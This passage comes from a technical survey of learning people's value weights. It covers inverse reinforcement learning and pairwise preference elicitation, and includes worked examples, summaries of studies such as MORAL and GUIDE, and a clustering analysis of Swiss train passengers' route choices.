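The learner falls short on professionalism, so that weight rises by half the gap of 0.134. It overshoots on proximity, so that weight falls by half the gap of 0.142. Both changes bring the next policy closer to the demonstrator's. The gap on professionalism will shrink to roughly 0.09, so the next change to that weight will be smaller. The search stops when the learner matches the demonstrator on both totals.

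With a fixed grounding, $\log Z$ is a convex function of the weights, so $\ell$ has no local maxima below the global one and the search can't get stuck at a false solution. The maximum can be flat, though. How sharply $\ell$ curves depends on how much the trajectories' scores vary, and if two values always rise and fall together, shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the fit. In Firefighters, agents that achieve more of one value achieve less of the other, which makes the weights comparatively easy to find. In Roadworld, fuel and time are correlated, and the algorithm reproduced the drivers' routes without always recovering their weights.

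### Results for six simulated agents

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on each of the six agents in the first table. With the true grounding, the recovered weights matched the true ones to three decimal places. With the grounding learned from comparisons, no weight was off by more than 0.002. For example, the algorithm recovered weights of 0.401 and 0.601 for the agent whose true weights were 0.4 and 0.6. The algorithm did not require the weights to sum to one, but their sums were close to one because it recovered the agents' degree of randomness along with their priorities.

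The researchers also checked whether the recovered value systems ranked trajectories as the agents would. On 1,000 random pairs, the two rankings agreed 99.2 to 99.6 per cent of the time, although most of these trajectories were worse than anything the agent would aim for. The grounding already scored every option and only two numbers were missing, so the demonstrations didn't need to show how the agent ranks its second-best options. The few disagreements came mostly from the grounding, which had a similar error rate when combined with the true weights.

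A third measure, the visit-count error, compares behaviour directly. It is the absolute difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's visit counts, averaged over all combinations of state and action:

$$\frac{1}{|S\times A|}\sum_{s,a}\big|\hat\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big|.$$

With the learned grounding, the final error was below 0.005 for every agent, but the weights and the ranking accuracy are better evidence of success. Firefighters has 8,400 combinations of state and action, and a trajectory makes only 50 visits, or about 0.006 per combination. If the counts are expected visits per trajectory, an average error of 0.005 would be nearly as large as the average count. The true errors may be much smaller, since 0.005 is the upper limit for any figure that rounds to 0.00.

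For all of these results, the algorithm used exact visit frequencies instead of counting visits in a finite set of demonstrations, as it is supposed to. The researchers had written the agents, so they could calculate the frequencies from the agents' exact policies. With the true grounding, the gradient is then exactly zero at the true weights, and a correct implementation should find them. The experiment confirms that the search works and that small errors in the grounding do little damage, but it does not show how many demonstrations a researcher would need.

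The published averages give a rough estimate of sampling error. For the agent that cares only about proximity, the recovered weights were correct to three decimals, yet the demonstrator averaged 4.262 on professionalism and the learner 4.229. Chance alone therefore produces differences of about 0.03 between averages over 1,000 trajectories. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 trajectories these differences would be about 0.1, not far below the 0.134 used in the worked step. An observer with 100 recorded call-outs might struggle to tell a professionalism weight of 0.2 from one of 0.4.

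The model also matched the agents unusually well, because the simulated firefighters chose their actions by soft value iteration, the same procedure the learner used to predict them. A human firefighter's mistakes will follow some other pattern. If the person is more or less consistent than the model predicts, the algorithm can account for this by scaling all the weights up or down. But if the mistakes affect one value more than the others, as when a tired firefighter skips equipment checks, the algorithm will infer that the person gives professionalism a lower priority.

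### From imitation to explanation

Early work on inverse reinforcement learning was less concerned with finding the right weights. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), had shown that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every policy equally good. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), got around the problem by matching features, which are measurable properties of each step. If the learner's expected total on each feature is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator's weights are non-negative and sum to one, then

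$$\left|\sum_k w_k\big(\hat A_k - \bar A_k\big)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The learner does almost exactly as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, whatever those are. This is enough for a car that should drive like its owner, but it does not determine what the owner values, because policies computed from different weights may match the same totals.

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 maximum-entropy model turned feature matching into a statistical estimation problem. Wulfmeier and colleagues extended it to neural networks in 2015, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted that version. The 2015 version compares how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state, while the adaptation also compares the actions they take there. The larger change is that each feature is now the learned score for a named value, so its weight can be read as a priority. In ordinary feature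 matching, a feature might be road curvature or one unit of a neural network.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to learn both the grounding and the weights from behaviour. In *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to each task in turn and found value systems coherent with the observed routes. They took 100 origin-destination pairs from real trips but generated the routes themselves instead of using the ones people had driven. The 2026 paper kept inverse reinforcement learning for the weights but used labelled comparisons to learn the grounding.

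Other researchers have estimated weights on known objectives for more practical reasons. Ikenaga and Arai (2024), in *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, need the weights to select the policy that suits a particular decision-maker from a Pareto-optimal set, in which no policy can be improved on one objective without losing on another. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) fits weights to a human demonstration and offers comparisons and written instructions as alternatives. It runs gradient descent from several initial sets of weights, including equal ones. It also assumes that a person's preferences stay constant over time, which averaging over many demonstrations requires too.

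Until recently, research on machine ethics rarely combined multi-objective reinforcement learning with inverse reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 and listed thirteen papers that used the first method and seven that used the second. Only one paper used both. That paper's test problems included a game of Tetris in which people had preferences about where the colours went.

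### Proofs of convergence

Even without false peaks, a procedure may never reach the top, because steps that are too large can overshoot indefinitely. Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, proved convergence for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and for guided cost learning, a related method that estimates $Z$ from sampled trajectories. Their proofs cover ordinary gradient descent and a projected version, which moves the weights back to the nearest permitted values after each step. Projection is useful if the weights must stay non-negative and sum to one.

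They proved the same for Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning, which is based on a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023) adds that, with this method, the learner's reward values come to match the expert's after a finite number of steps. The learner's best solutions also match the expert's when the objectives have a lexicographic order.

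These guarantees cover the search and imitation. A learner can still match an expert's rewards with weights that differ from the expert's, as some of the Roadworld results show.

### Demonstrations without value labels

If nobody has supplied a grounding, a researcher can look for one in the differences between people. Drivers who share the same underlying objectives but weight them differently will have rewards that are different mixtures of the same ingredients. Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, separate the ingredients from the mixtures. The method arranges the demonstrators' rewards in a matrix $Q$, with a row for each demonstrator and a column for each state and action, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

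$$Q \approx W H.$$

Each row of $H$ is a shared objective, and each row of $W$ contains one demonstrator's weights. *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also estimates weights and rewards together and keeps the weights within their constraints. It criticises earlier methods for ignoring those constraints or assuming that the rewards are known, and reports better estimates on basic benchmark problems.

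As with a single driver, several combinations of objectives and weights can fit the observed choices equally well. Suppose there are two drivers and three routes, with scores written as costs so that none are negative. Driver A weights time at 2/3 and fuel at 1/3, and driver B does the reverse.

| | City route | Highway | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.80 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Fuel | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
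| Driver A's total cost | 1.87 | 1.80 | 2.33 |
| Driver B's total cost | 1.93 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

The method's only input is the last two rows. Time and fuel, with the weights above, reproduce these rows exactly, but so would using driver A's total cost and driver B's total cost as the two objectives. In this second factorisation, each driver cares about only one objective, and neither objective is time or fuel.

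As before, the ban on negative weights helps if some demonstrators have extreme priorities. For example, a third driver who cares only about time would rule out the second factorisation. Even when the method recovers the right factors, it doesn't label them. Someone has to look at a list of numbers for each state and action and decide whether it represents efficiency, impatience or a dislike of narrow streets. A researcher who wants to report what people value can avoid much of this interpretation by using a labelled grounding.

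Shah and colleagues take an intermediate route. They assume the features are known but the source of each demonstration is not. In their test, two kinds of agent cross a small grid to reach a goal. One prefers grass and the other rocks, and neither can enter water. The algorithm receives ten trajectories from each kind, shuffled together. It first estimates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group. It then updates each group's weights with the gradient described above, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group. The algorithm repeats these two steps.

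The method found a strong positive weight on grass for one group and on rocks for the other. It also gave each group a negative weight on the terrain that the other preferred, which the value-system model would not allow. But the evidence for two groups was weak. Over 50 repetitions, the average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.70 with two sets of weights and −203.73 with one. Shah and colleagues report the improvement as statistically significant, but for 20 trajectories it makes the data less than twice as probable. The researcher must also specify the number of groups in advance.

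The same study tries to separate what agents dislike from what they cannot do. A driver who never crosses a certain bridge may find it unpleasant, or the bridge may be closed to private cars. If the model omits the closure, the detour will make the driver seem to care less about time. Shah and colleagues therefore infer forbidden states along with the weights, by testing whether ruling out an unvisited state makes the demonstrations more probable. The method correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked some passable squares as forbidden because neither kind of agent had visited them.

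Comparisons can include options that nobody chose. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) develops a theory of multi-objective inverse learning from noisy judgements between pairs of options instead of demonstrations.

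## Learning value weights and rankings from pairwise choices

A researcher who watches a driver has to wait for informative trade-offs to come up. In a pairwise comparison, the researcher chooses which two options to present, and each answer rules out some of the value weights the driver could have.

Suppose the grounding is known. Let $w$ be the weight on efficiency, which leaves $1-w$ for sustainability. A driver who chooses the highway (route 2) over the city centre (route 1) must give the highway the higher total:

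$$-2.1w-1.2(1-w) \;>\; -1.8w-2.0(1-w).$$

This simplifies to $0.8(1-w) > 0.3w$, so $w$ must be below 0.8/1.1, or about 0.727. This is the same limit as the 8/3 ratio found earlier, rewritten for weights that sum to one.

On another journey, a fast route scores −1.0 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a frugal route scores −1.5 and −1.0. If the same driver takes the fast route, then $0.5w > 1.0(1-w)$, so $w$ is above 0.667. Together, the two choices put $w$ between 0.667 and 0.727. Combining them assumes that the driver applies the same weights on both journeys. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly.

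With three values, the possible weights form a triangle, and each choice cuts it along a straight line and rules out one side. A pair in which one route is better on every value rules out nothing, because all weights lead to the same choice. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) therefore used only pairs with a real conflict when it applied this method to 80 people who had judged language models' answers. It turned every strict preference in each person's first one to eight comparisons into a constraint. If someone's choices contradict each other, no weights satisfy all the constraints. The person may have made a slip or may not follow a weighted sum at all, and the constraints alone can't show which.

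### Allowing for errors

Under strict constraints, a single slip can rule out the true weight for good. The probabilistic version starts with a distribution over weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer $q_t$:

$$p(w \mid q_1,\dots,q_n) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(q_t \mid w).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the weighted totals, usually gives the probability of an answer, so the closer two totals are, the more likely an error is. The table shows three candidate weights that are equally probable at the start. It multiplies the gaps between totals by 10 to represent a fairly consistent driver.

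| Efficiency weight | Chance of taking the highway | Probability after that answer | Chance of taking the fast route | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

Strict constraints would have eliminated 0.5 and 0.9, but here both remain possible, and later answers could raise the probability of either. The distribution narrows faster when the answers are assumed to be more consistent. Without the factor of 10, the same two answers would leave the three candidates at 32, 34 and 34 per cent, almost where they began.

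### Choosing the next question

If one option is better on efficiency by $a$ and worse on sustainability by $b$, the agent's choice shows whether $w$ is above or below $b/(a+b)$. If the agent chooses without errors, the best question puts this cutoff in the middle of the remaining band. For the band from 0.667 to 0.727, one route could be 0.3 better on efficiency and 0.7 worse on sustainability than the other, which puts the cutoff at 0.7. Starting from the full range of 0 to 1, ten halvings would leave a band about 0.001 wide.

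With errors, "the middle" needs a new definition. One early rule, volume removal, picks the pair of trajectories that maximises

$$\min\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(\tau\succ\tau'\mid w)\big],\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(\tau'\succ\tau\mid w)\big]\Big).$$

Each expectation is the share of the distribution that one of the answers would remove, and the question's score is the smaller of the two. The highest possible score is 0.5. For the three equally probable candidates, comparing the city route with the highway scores 0.46. But comparing two identical routes scores 0.5, because both answers are equally likely under every weight, even though the answer would give no information about the weights. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, reports that researchers found volume removal ill-posed and identified cases where it fails.

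Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the driver's own uncertainty from the researcher's:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[P(\tau\succ\tau'\mid w)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P(\tau\succ\tau'\mid w))\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. Identical routes score 1 − 1 = 0, and the city route against the highway scores 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35. A good question is therefore one whose answer the researcher can't predict but the driver finds easy to give. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain with volume removal in experiments that included people judging a physical robot's movements. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and faster learning. Offering "about equal" as a third answer helped volume removal a great deal, but information gain still converged faster.

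The best question also depends on what the answers are for. Among the city route, the highway and the back road, the highway has the highest total for every efficiency weight between 0.182 and 0.727. If those are the only routes on offer, narrowing the weight further within that range can't change the recommendation, though it would still help a researcher who wants to describe someone's values. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) picks the pair with the largest expected improvement to the final decision. *VISTA* (2026) applies a similar idea to surveys that adapt a language model to its user. It selects the question most informative about the answers it has to predict, and it can stop earlier for some users than for others.

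Other recent work refines the search. *QUIVER* (2026) divides the expected information from a question by the effort it takes, so an easy question can be chosen over a more informative but tedious one. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) assumes that people fall into a few types. It uses some questions to identify a person's type and others to refine the weights within that type.

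All of these rules base the next question on earlier answers, which is risky if those answers are unreliable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two such methods with random questions on simulated people. The Bayesian method kept its advantage over random questions when answers were noisy mainly on close calls, but mostly lost it when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. When simulated people switched to entirely new weights partway through, the Bayesian method recovered within about 20 questions with five features, but with ten features both methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. Selecting questions also helped little when the person's real rule was far from a weighted sum.

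Some evidence suggests that people vary like this. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, making 60 comparisons in each of ten sessions. On some repeated comparisons, participants departed from their own majority choice in 10 to 18 per cent of answers, and many participants' weights shifted from session to session.

### What to ask about

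A researcher could ask people to compare single steps, whole trajectories, policies or the values themselves. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) questions whether people can usefully compare single steps, because a driver has little basis for preferring one isolated turn to another. Whole routes are easier to judge, but a single route misrepresents a policy whose results vary. In the paper's example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. Someone who sees only the 40-minute drive would compare it with the subway without knowing about the risk of a three-hour trip.

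They solve this by showing each policy as a short list of trajectories with probabilities. For $k$ objectives, $k+1$ trajectories are always enough to reproduce the policy's average scores exactly. A random sample of trajectories would be simpler to produce but could omit rare events such as crashes, which matter most to a user who cares about safety.

A driver asked to rate efficiency directly has to invent a number, such as "0.7". *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) argues that people find comparisons easier than numerical scores and answer them more consistently over time. Comparing two values avoids the number, but ranking efficiency above sustainability implies that $w$ is above 0.5 only if the driver has the alignment functions' units in mind. A choice between two routes doesn't have this problem, because the routes fix the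 amounts being compared.

*Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) also uses judgements of whole alternatives to infer both the weights and the levels that a person aspires to on each objective. It acknowledges that the quality of the result is limited by how consistent the person's judgements are.

### From a rank order to numerical weights

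Knowing that a driver ranks efficiency above sustainability is much less informative than knowing the weights. Drivers with efficiency weights of 0.6 and 0.9 both rank efficiency above sustainability, but the first takes the highway and the second takes the city route. With three values, a complete ranking only narrows the weights to a sixth of the triangle of possible weights.

A study may need only a rank order, for example to report which values usually take priority when they conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares rankings inferred from language models' choices in dilemmas with the models' stated preferences. It warns that forcing a choice between two answers makes the results highly sensitive to framing, so it allows other answers.

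To get numbers from choices, a researcher has to vary an option until the person is indifferent. Shao and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for a setting with known rewards and unknown weights:

1. For each objective, compute the policy that is best on that objective alone. Have the user compare these policies, and keep the winner as a benchmark.
2. Find further policies whose scores differ from the benchmark's in as many independent ways as possible.
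3. Compare each of them with a lottery between the benchmark and doing nothing, and adjust the odds by repeated halving until the user can't tell which is better.
4. Solve the resulting equations for the weights.

Suppose the benchmark earns one unit of efficiency, another policy earns one unit of sustainability, and doing nothing earns zero. A driver who is indifferent between the sustainable policy and a 50 per cent chance of the benchmark values a unit of sustainability half as much as a unit of efficiency, so the weights are 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability. For someone choosing coffee beans, the researchers suggest that diluting the coffee with water could serve as the lottery.

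The number of questions grows in proportion to $k\log(k/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference in total value that the user can notice. This number is small even for users who notice small differences. The guarantee on the final policy is weaker, because the bound on the value lost shrinks only with the cube root of $\varepsilon$, so halving the bound requires dividing $\varepsilon$ by eight. The proof also assumes that users never make a mistake on differences they can notice.

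### MORAL: demonstrations first, comparisons second

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines pairwise comparisons with inverse reinforcement learning. It first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The reward function comes from the second network. The weights learned from the comparisons apply to the demonstrators' norms, such as "what the helper does", rather than to named values.

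The second stage finds the weights while it trains the agent. It begins with a uniform distribution over non-negative weights, trains the agent on the average weighted reward, and collects pairs of trajectories from the agent's behaviour. A judge compares the two trajectories in the pair with the highest volume-removal score, and the answer updates the distribution. A reward with large values could let one answer eliminate most of the distribution, so the researchers first divide each reward by the total its imitation policy earns.

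They tested the method in two grid worlds. In Emergency, an agent has 75 steps to escort six lost people and to use a fire extinguisher in the corner of a 6 × 6 grid. The agent received a reward for using the extinguisher and learned from 50 artificial demonstrations to help people. A simulated judge preferred the trajectory that saved more people and broke ties by comparing time at the extinguisher.

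| | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Score for extinguishing fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single reward learned from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The rival method learns one reward from comparisons alone, without demonstrations or a ready-made reward for the extinguisher, so it was given extra comparisons to make up for the missing information. The table shows that prior knowledge can replace many comparisons, but not how much keeping several rewards separate helps on its own.

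Delivery is a 16 × 16 grid where the agent can deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and breaks any vase it steps on. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided vases. The simulated judge had a target ratio, such as three deliveries for each person helped and each tile cleaned, and preferred whichever of two trajectories came closer to it. After 25 comparisons, most of the learned policies nearly matched their targets. The experiment tests only behaviour, because a judge who aims for a ratio has no true weights to recover.

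Peschl and colleagues also tried a hostile judge who always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators' rewards discouraged breaking them and no mixture with non-negative weights could reverse that. For the same reason, a judge could not correct a bad habit that all the demonstrators shared.

With selected questions, the mismatch between behaviour and target fell as the number of questions grew, whereas 50 random questions gave a worse result than 25. Replacing 10 per cent of the answers with random ones increased the mismatch sharply. Even so, selected questions with 30 per cent random answers did slightly better than random questions with no random answers. No people took part in any of these tests.

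### Work since MORAL

Later methods differ mainly in what they require of the judge. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the judge receives a set of weights and two trajectories, and decides which trajectory is better under those weights. The answers can then train a reward for each objective and a policy that adapts to any weights. Drago, Mussi and colleagues object in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) that this is a heavy burden, because the judge has to put numbers on each objective before combining them.

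They instead let the judge give an additional answer, that two trajectories are incomparable. This is different from calling them equally good, since a judge may be unable to rank a fast, dangerous route against a slow, safe one without considering them of equal worth. Most methods discard such answers as errors, but here they are evidence of a conflict between objectives. They aren't enough to identify the objectives, however. Under the proposed model, even unlimited answers determine only the sum of the objectives exactly, and with three or more objectives, infinitely many different sets fit the answers equally well.

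*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that advises investors and varies the type of question it asks them. The program keeps 200 candidate sets of weights and updates their probabilities after each answer. It can ask investors to choose between two portfolios, compare two priorities or state a firm rule, and it also converts free text such as "I love volatility" into evidence about the weights. It then asks the question expected to provide the most information, after some corrections to that estimate.

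Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five simulated investors with 75 portfolios to choose from, and measured regret, the value an investor loses by taking the recommended portfolio instead of the best one. Average regret was 0.278 after one exchange and 0.038 after five, when it was more than 90 per cent lower than that of two earlier systems. A version limited to portfolio comparisons began at 0.279, so the variety of questions can't explain the early advantage. Both versions took their starting assumptions from a survey of real investors and looked for relevant priorities before refining the weights. Later in the conversation, the full version's regret fluctuated for two of the investors, while the comparison-only version kept improving and ended with lower regret. The researchers suspect that a rarely used type of question can look informative but disturb an already good estimate.

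### How many noisy comparisons are enough

Cherukuri and Lala derive general bounds for judges who make mistakes. Their algorithm estimates only the weights and takes each option's score on each objective as given, although the paper's title mentions learning rewards. They assume that the judge's preferences follow a weighted sum of the scores, that errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that score differences between options are bounded.

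The weights are identifiable when the differences between the compared options span all $d$ objectives. If every pair of routes were equally comfortable, no number of answers would reveal the weight on comfort. The condition also fails if two values always vary in fixed proportion, as fuel and time can when learning a grounding. Diverse pairs are therefore more useful than many similar ones.

When the condition holds, the theorem puts the number of comparisons needed at

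$$N = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the weights, up to a constant, and $\delta$ the permitted chance of missing it. Twice as many values need twice as many comparisons, and half the error needs four times as many. The unspecified constant prevents anyone from converting this into a number of questions for a real study.

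The published proof doesn't quite support the formula. It bounds the error in the loss function by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, then takes a square root to get the error in the weights. By these steps, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error would take 16 times as many. The stated rate is still plausible, because it is the usual rate for logistic regression, the statistical method the algorithm uses.

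Cherukuri and Lala also give a lower bound proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, which they present as a limit on any algorithm. Their proof assumes that the pairs arrive at random, so it doesn't establish a limit for methods that choose their questions. Shao and colleagues need far fewer questions, only a logarithmic number, partly because their algorithm chooses every question and partly because they assume users don't make random errors.

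The accompanying experiment simulated a thermostat that trades energy efficiency against comfort. The judge's true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the estimates averaged 0.232 and 0.768. This error of 0.07 is larger than the entire range of weights still possible for the driver after two error-free answers. Ordinary logistic regression, one of the simpler methods tested for comparison, recovered the weights almost as well, with a total error of 0.139 against 0.136.

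## Learning the value systems of groups of people

Estimating one person's weights can take many answers, and a survey may collect only a few from each person. Pooling everyone's answers provides more data but can produce a value system that nobody holds. Suppose half of a city's drivers put a weight of 0.9 on efficiency and prefer the city route, while the other half put a weight of 0.1 on it and prefer the back road. At the average weight of 0.5, the highway has the highest total, so a navigation program using the average would recommend a route that is no driver's first choice.

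Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) look for something between one value system per person and one for everybody. They model a society as a single shared grounding, a small number of value systems built on it, and an assignment of each person to one of those value systems. People assigned to the same value system form a cluster. The number of clusters can range from one to the number of people, but the researchers expect a small number to do well because culture shapes people's priorities and should produce regularities within social groups. All clusters share the grounding so that different people's value systems refer to the same meanings and can be compared.

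### Three measures of a society's value system

All three measures rest on discordance, which is the share of a person's comparisons on which two rankings disagree. For person $j$, write it as $d_j$. With $n$ people, the measures are:

$$\text{coherence}_k = 1-\frac1n\sum_{j} d_j\big(A_k,\;y_{jk}\big)$$

$$\text{representativeness} = 1-\frac1n\sum_{j} d_j\big(W_{\beta(j)},\;y_j\big)$$

$$\text{conciseness} = \min_{l\neq l'}\;\frac1n\sum_{j} d_j\big(W_l,\;W_{l'}\big)$$

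Coherence, introduced earlier, measures shared meaning. In the formula, $A_k$ is the shared alignment function for value $k$, and $y_{jk}$ is person $j$'s answers about that value. A grounding's overall coherence is the average over the values. Representativeness concerns priorities and compares person $j$'s overall choices, $y_j$, with the ranking produced by the weights of that person's cluster, $W_{\beta(j)}$. Both measures average within each person first, so someone who answered 200 questions counts no more than someone who answered nine.

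Conciseness compares the clusters with each other, without using the answers. It is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar value systems disagree, so a low figure means that at least one cluster is nearly redundant. Value systems with different weights can still have a conciseness of zero. For example, drivers with efficiency weights of 0.6 and 2/3 both rank the highway first, the city route second and the back road last, so they agree on every comparison of these three routes. A driver with a weight of 0.9 ranks the city route above the highway. Pairing this driver with either of the other two gives a conciseness of 0.33, because they disagree on one comparison out of three.

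Adding clusters tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance them, the researchers adapt the Dunn index, a standard measure of clustering quality, and maximise

$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}}.$$

Only groundings with the highest achievable coherence may compete, which limits how far people's choices can influence what the values mean.

### Assign, refit, repeat

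The program alternates between assigning people to clusters and refitting the weights, a method called expectation–maximisation. Shah and colleagues' algorithm does much the same with demonstrations from two kinds of agent, but this program assigns each person wholly to one cluster. The researchers adapted the method from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which used it to cluster preferences about language models' output.

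1. Assign each person to the cluster whose value system disagrees with the fewest of that person's choices.
2. Adjust the weights of every cluster, and the neural networks for the shared grounding, to reduce a combined error.
3. Raise the penalty for grounding errors on any value whose coherence has dropped below its best level so far.
4. Return to the first step.

The combined error in the second step is

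$$L_{\text{choices}} \;-\; L_{\text{separation}} \;+\; \sum_k \lambda_k L_k.$$

The first term measures how badly the clusters predict their members' choices. The second rewards clusters for making different predictions, using a smooth measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities. It replaces conciseness, which counts disagreements and so changes in jumps, leaving gradient descent with no usable gradient. The last term adds up the errors on the value-specific labels, each multiplied by its own penalty $\lambda_k$, which starts at 0.01. To give the grounding priority over the choices, each penalty grows while coherence on its value is below the best yet seen, and slowly decays once coherence is back at that level.

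This alternation can get stuck. If every cluster starts with weights that favour comfort, people who care about time and people who care about cost may land in the same cluster, and its weights will settle on a compromise that fits both groups well enough that neither is reassigned. The algorithm therefore has an outer loop modelled on evolution. The program keeps a handful of candidate solutions in memory, picks one (better ones more often), and sometimes mutates it before refitting. A mutation either deletes a cluster and reassigns its members at random or creates a new cluster and moves some people into it. It also adds random noise to the weights and the grounding. When the memory is full, the program discards the worst candidate but always keeps those with the best coherence and the best index.

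### Swiss train passengers

The researchers tried the method on the Swiss rail survey, in which the 388 passengers each made nine choices between two train routes. R Documentation's *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData* describes it as a stated-choice survey, so it recorded choices between routes described on a questionnaire, not actual journeys. Each route had a travel time, a price, a number of changes and a headway (the interval between trains). According to the data dictionary from Apollo, a software package for modelling choices, the average route took about 53 minutes, cost about 20 Swiss francs and involved one change, with a train every 32 minutes.

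The three values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The value-specific labels came from the researchers' own rules, and the learned grounding reproduced all of them.

The single value system described earlier put 0.99 of its weight on comfort and reproduced 80.7 per cent of choices. Two clusters reproduced only 81.5 per cent, and three reproduced 84.5 per cent. The index was highest for two clusters, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in representativeness was easier to see. The number of clusters was therefore partly their judgement. The algorithm could not choose the number itself, since it always used as many clusters as it was allowed, up to twelve, the largest limit tested.

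The table gives the three-cluster results, averaged over ten runs.

| | Comfort cluster | Time cluster | Cost cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 262 | 88 | 38 |
| Weight on time | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Weight on cost | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Weight on comfort | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Choices reproduced | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| On business trips (9% of everyone) | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| On shopping trips (8% of everyone) | 9% | 3% | 16% |
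| Average household income (francs) | 75,090 | 84,128 | 69,294 |

Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar value systems differed on about 43 per cent of the comparisons. These are clearly different ways of choosing a train, but it is harder to establish whether they correspond to different groups of passengers.

The improvement in fit is weak evidence for it. The rise from 80.7 to 84.5 per cent amounts to predicting about a third of a choice more out of each person's nine. The study also scored the clusters on the same choices it had used to assign people to them, which inflates the fit. Two value systems that disagree on 43 per cent of comparisons disagree on roughly four of a person's nine. Someone who made those four choices by tossing a coin would agree, on average, with a value system picked in advance on two of them, but would agree with whichever of the two value systems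 fitted better on 2.75. That difference of three quarters of a choice is larger than the gain the clusters produced. Most passengers don't choose at random, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but measuring it would require choices that had been held back from the program. Differences in training do not explain the gain, because the single-cluster model received about five times as many training steps as any three-cluster candidate.

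The trip purposes are better evidence because the program did not use them. About 20 of the 88 people in the time cluster were travelling on business, compared with about eight expected in a random group of that size. The link with shopping is much weaker than it looks in percentages. One cluster of 38 people had twice the average share of shoppers, but that means six shoppers instead of three, and about 24 of the 32 shoppers in the survey were in the comfort cluster. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across runs, but every run used the same 388 people, so this shows that the algorithm is stable, not that other shoppers would behave the same way.

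Given the business result, the time cluster may represent a kind of journey as much as a kind of person, since each person answered about only one kind of trip. Someone who pays for speed on the way to a client may look for the cheapest ticket on a Saturday, but the survey would record only one of these choices. The researchers propose value systems that adapt to context as future work.

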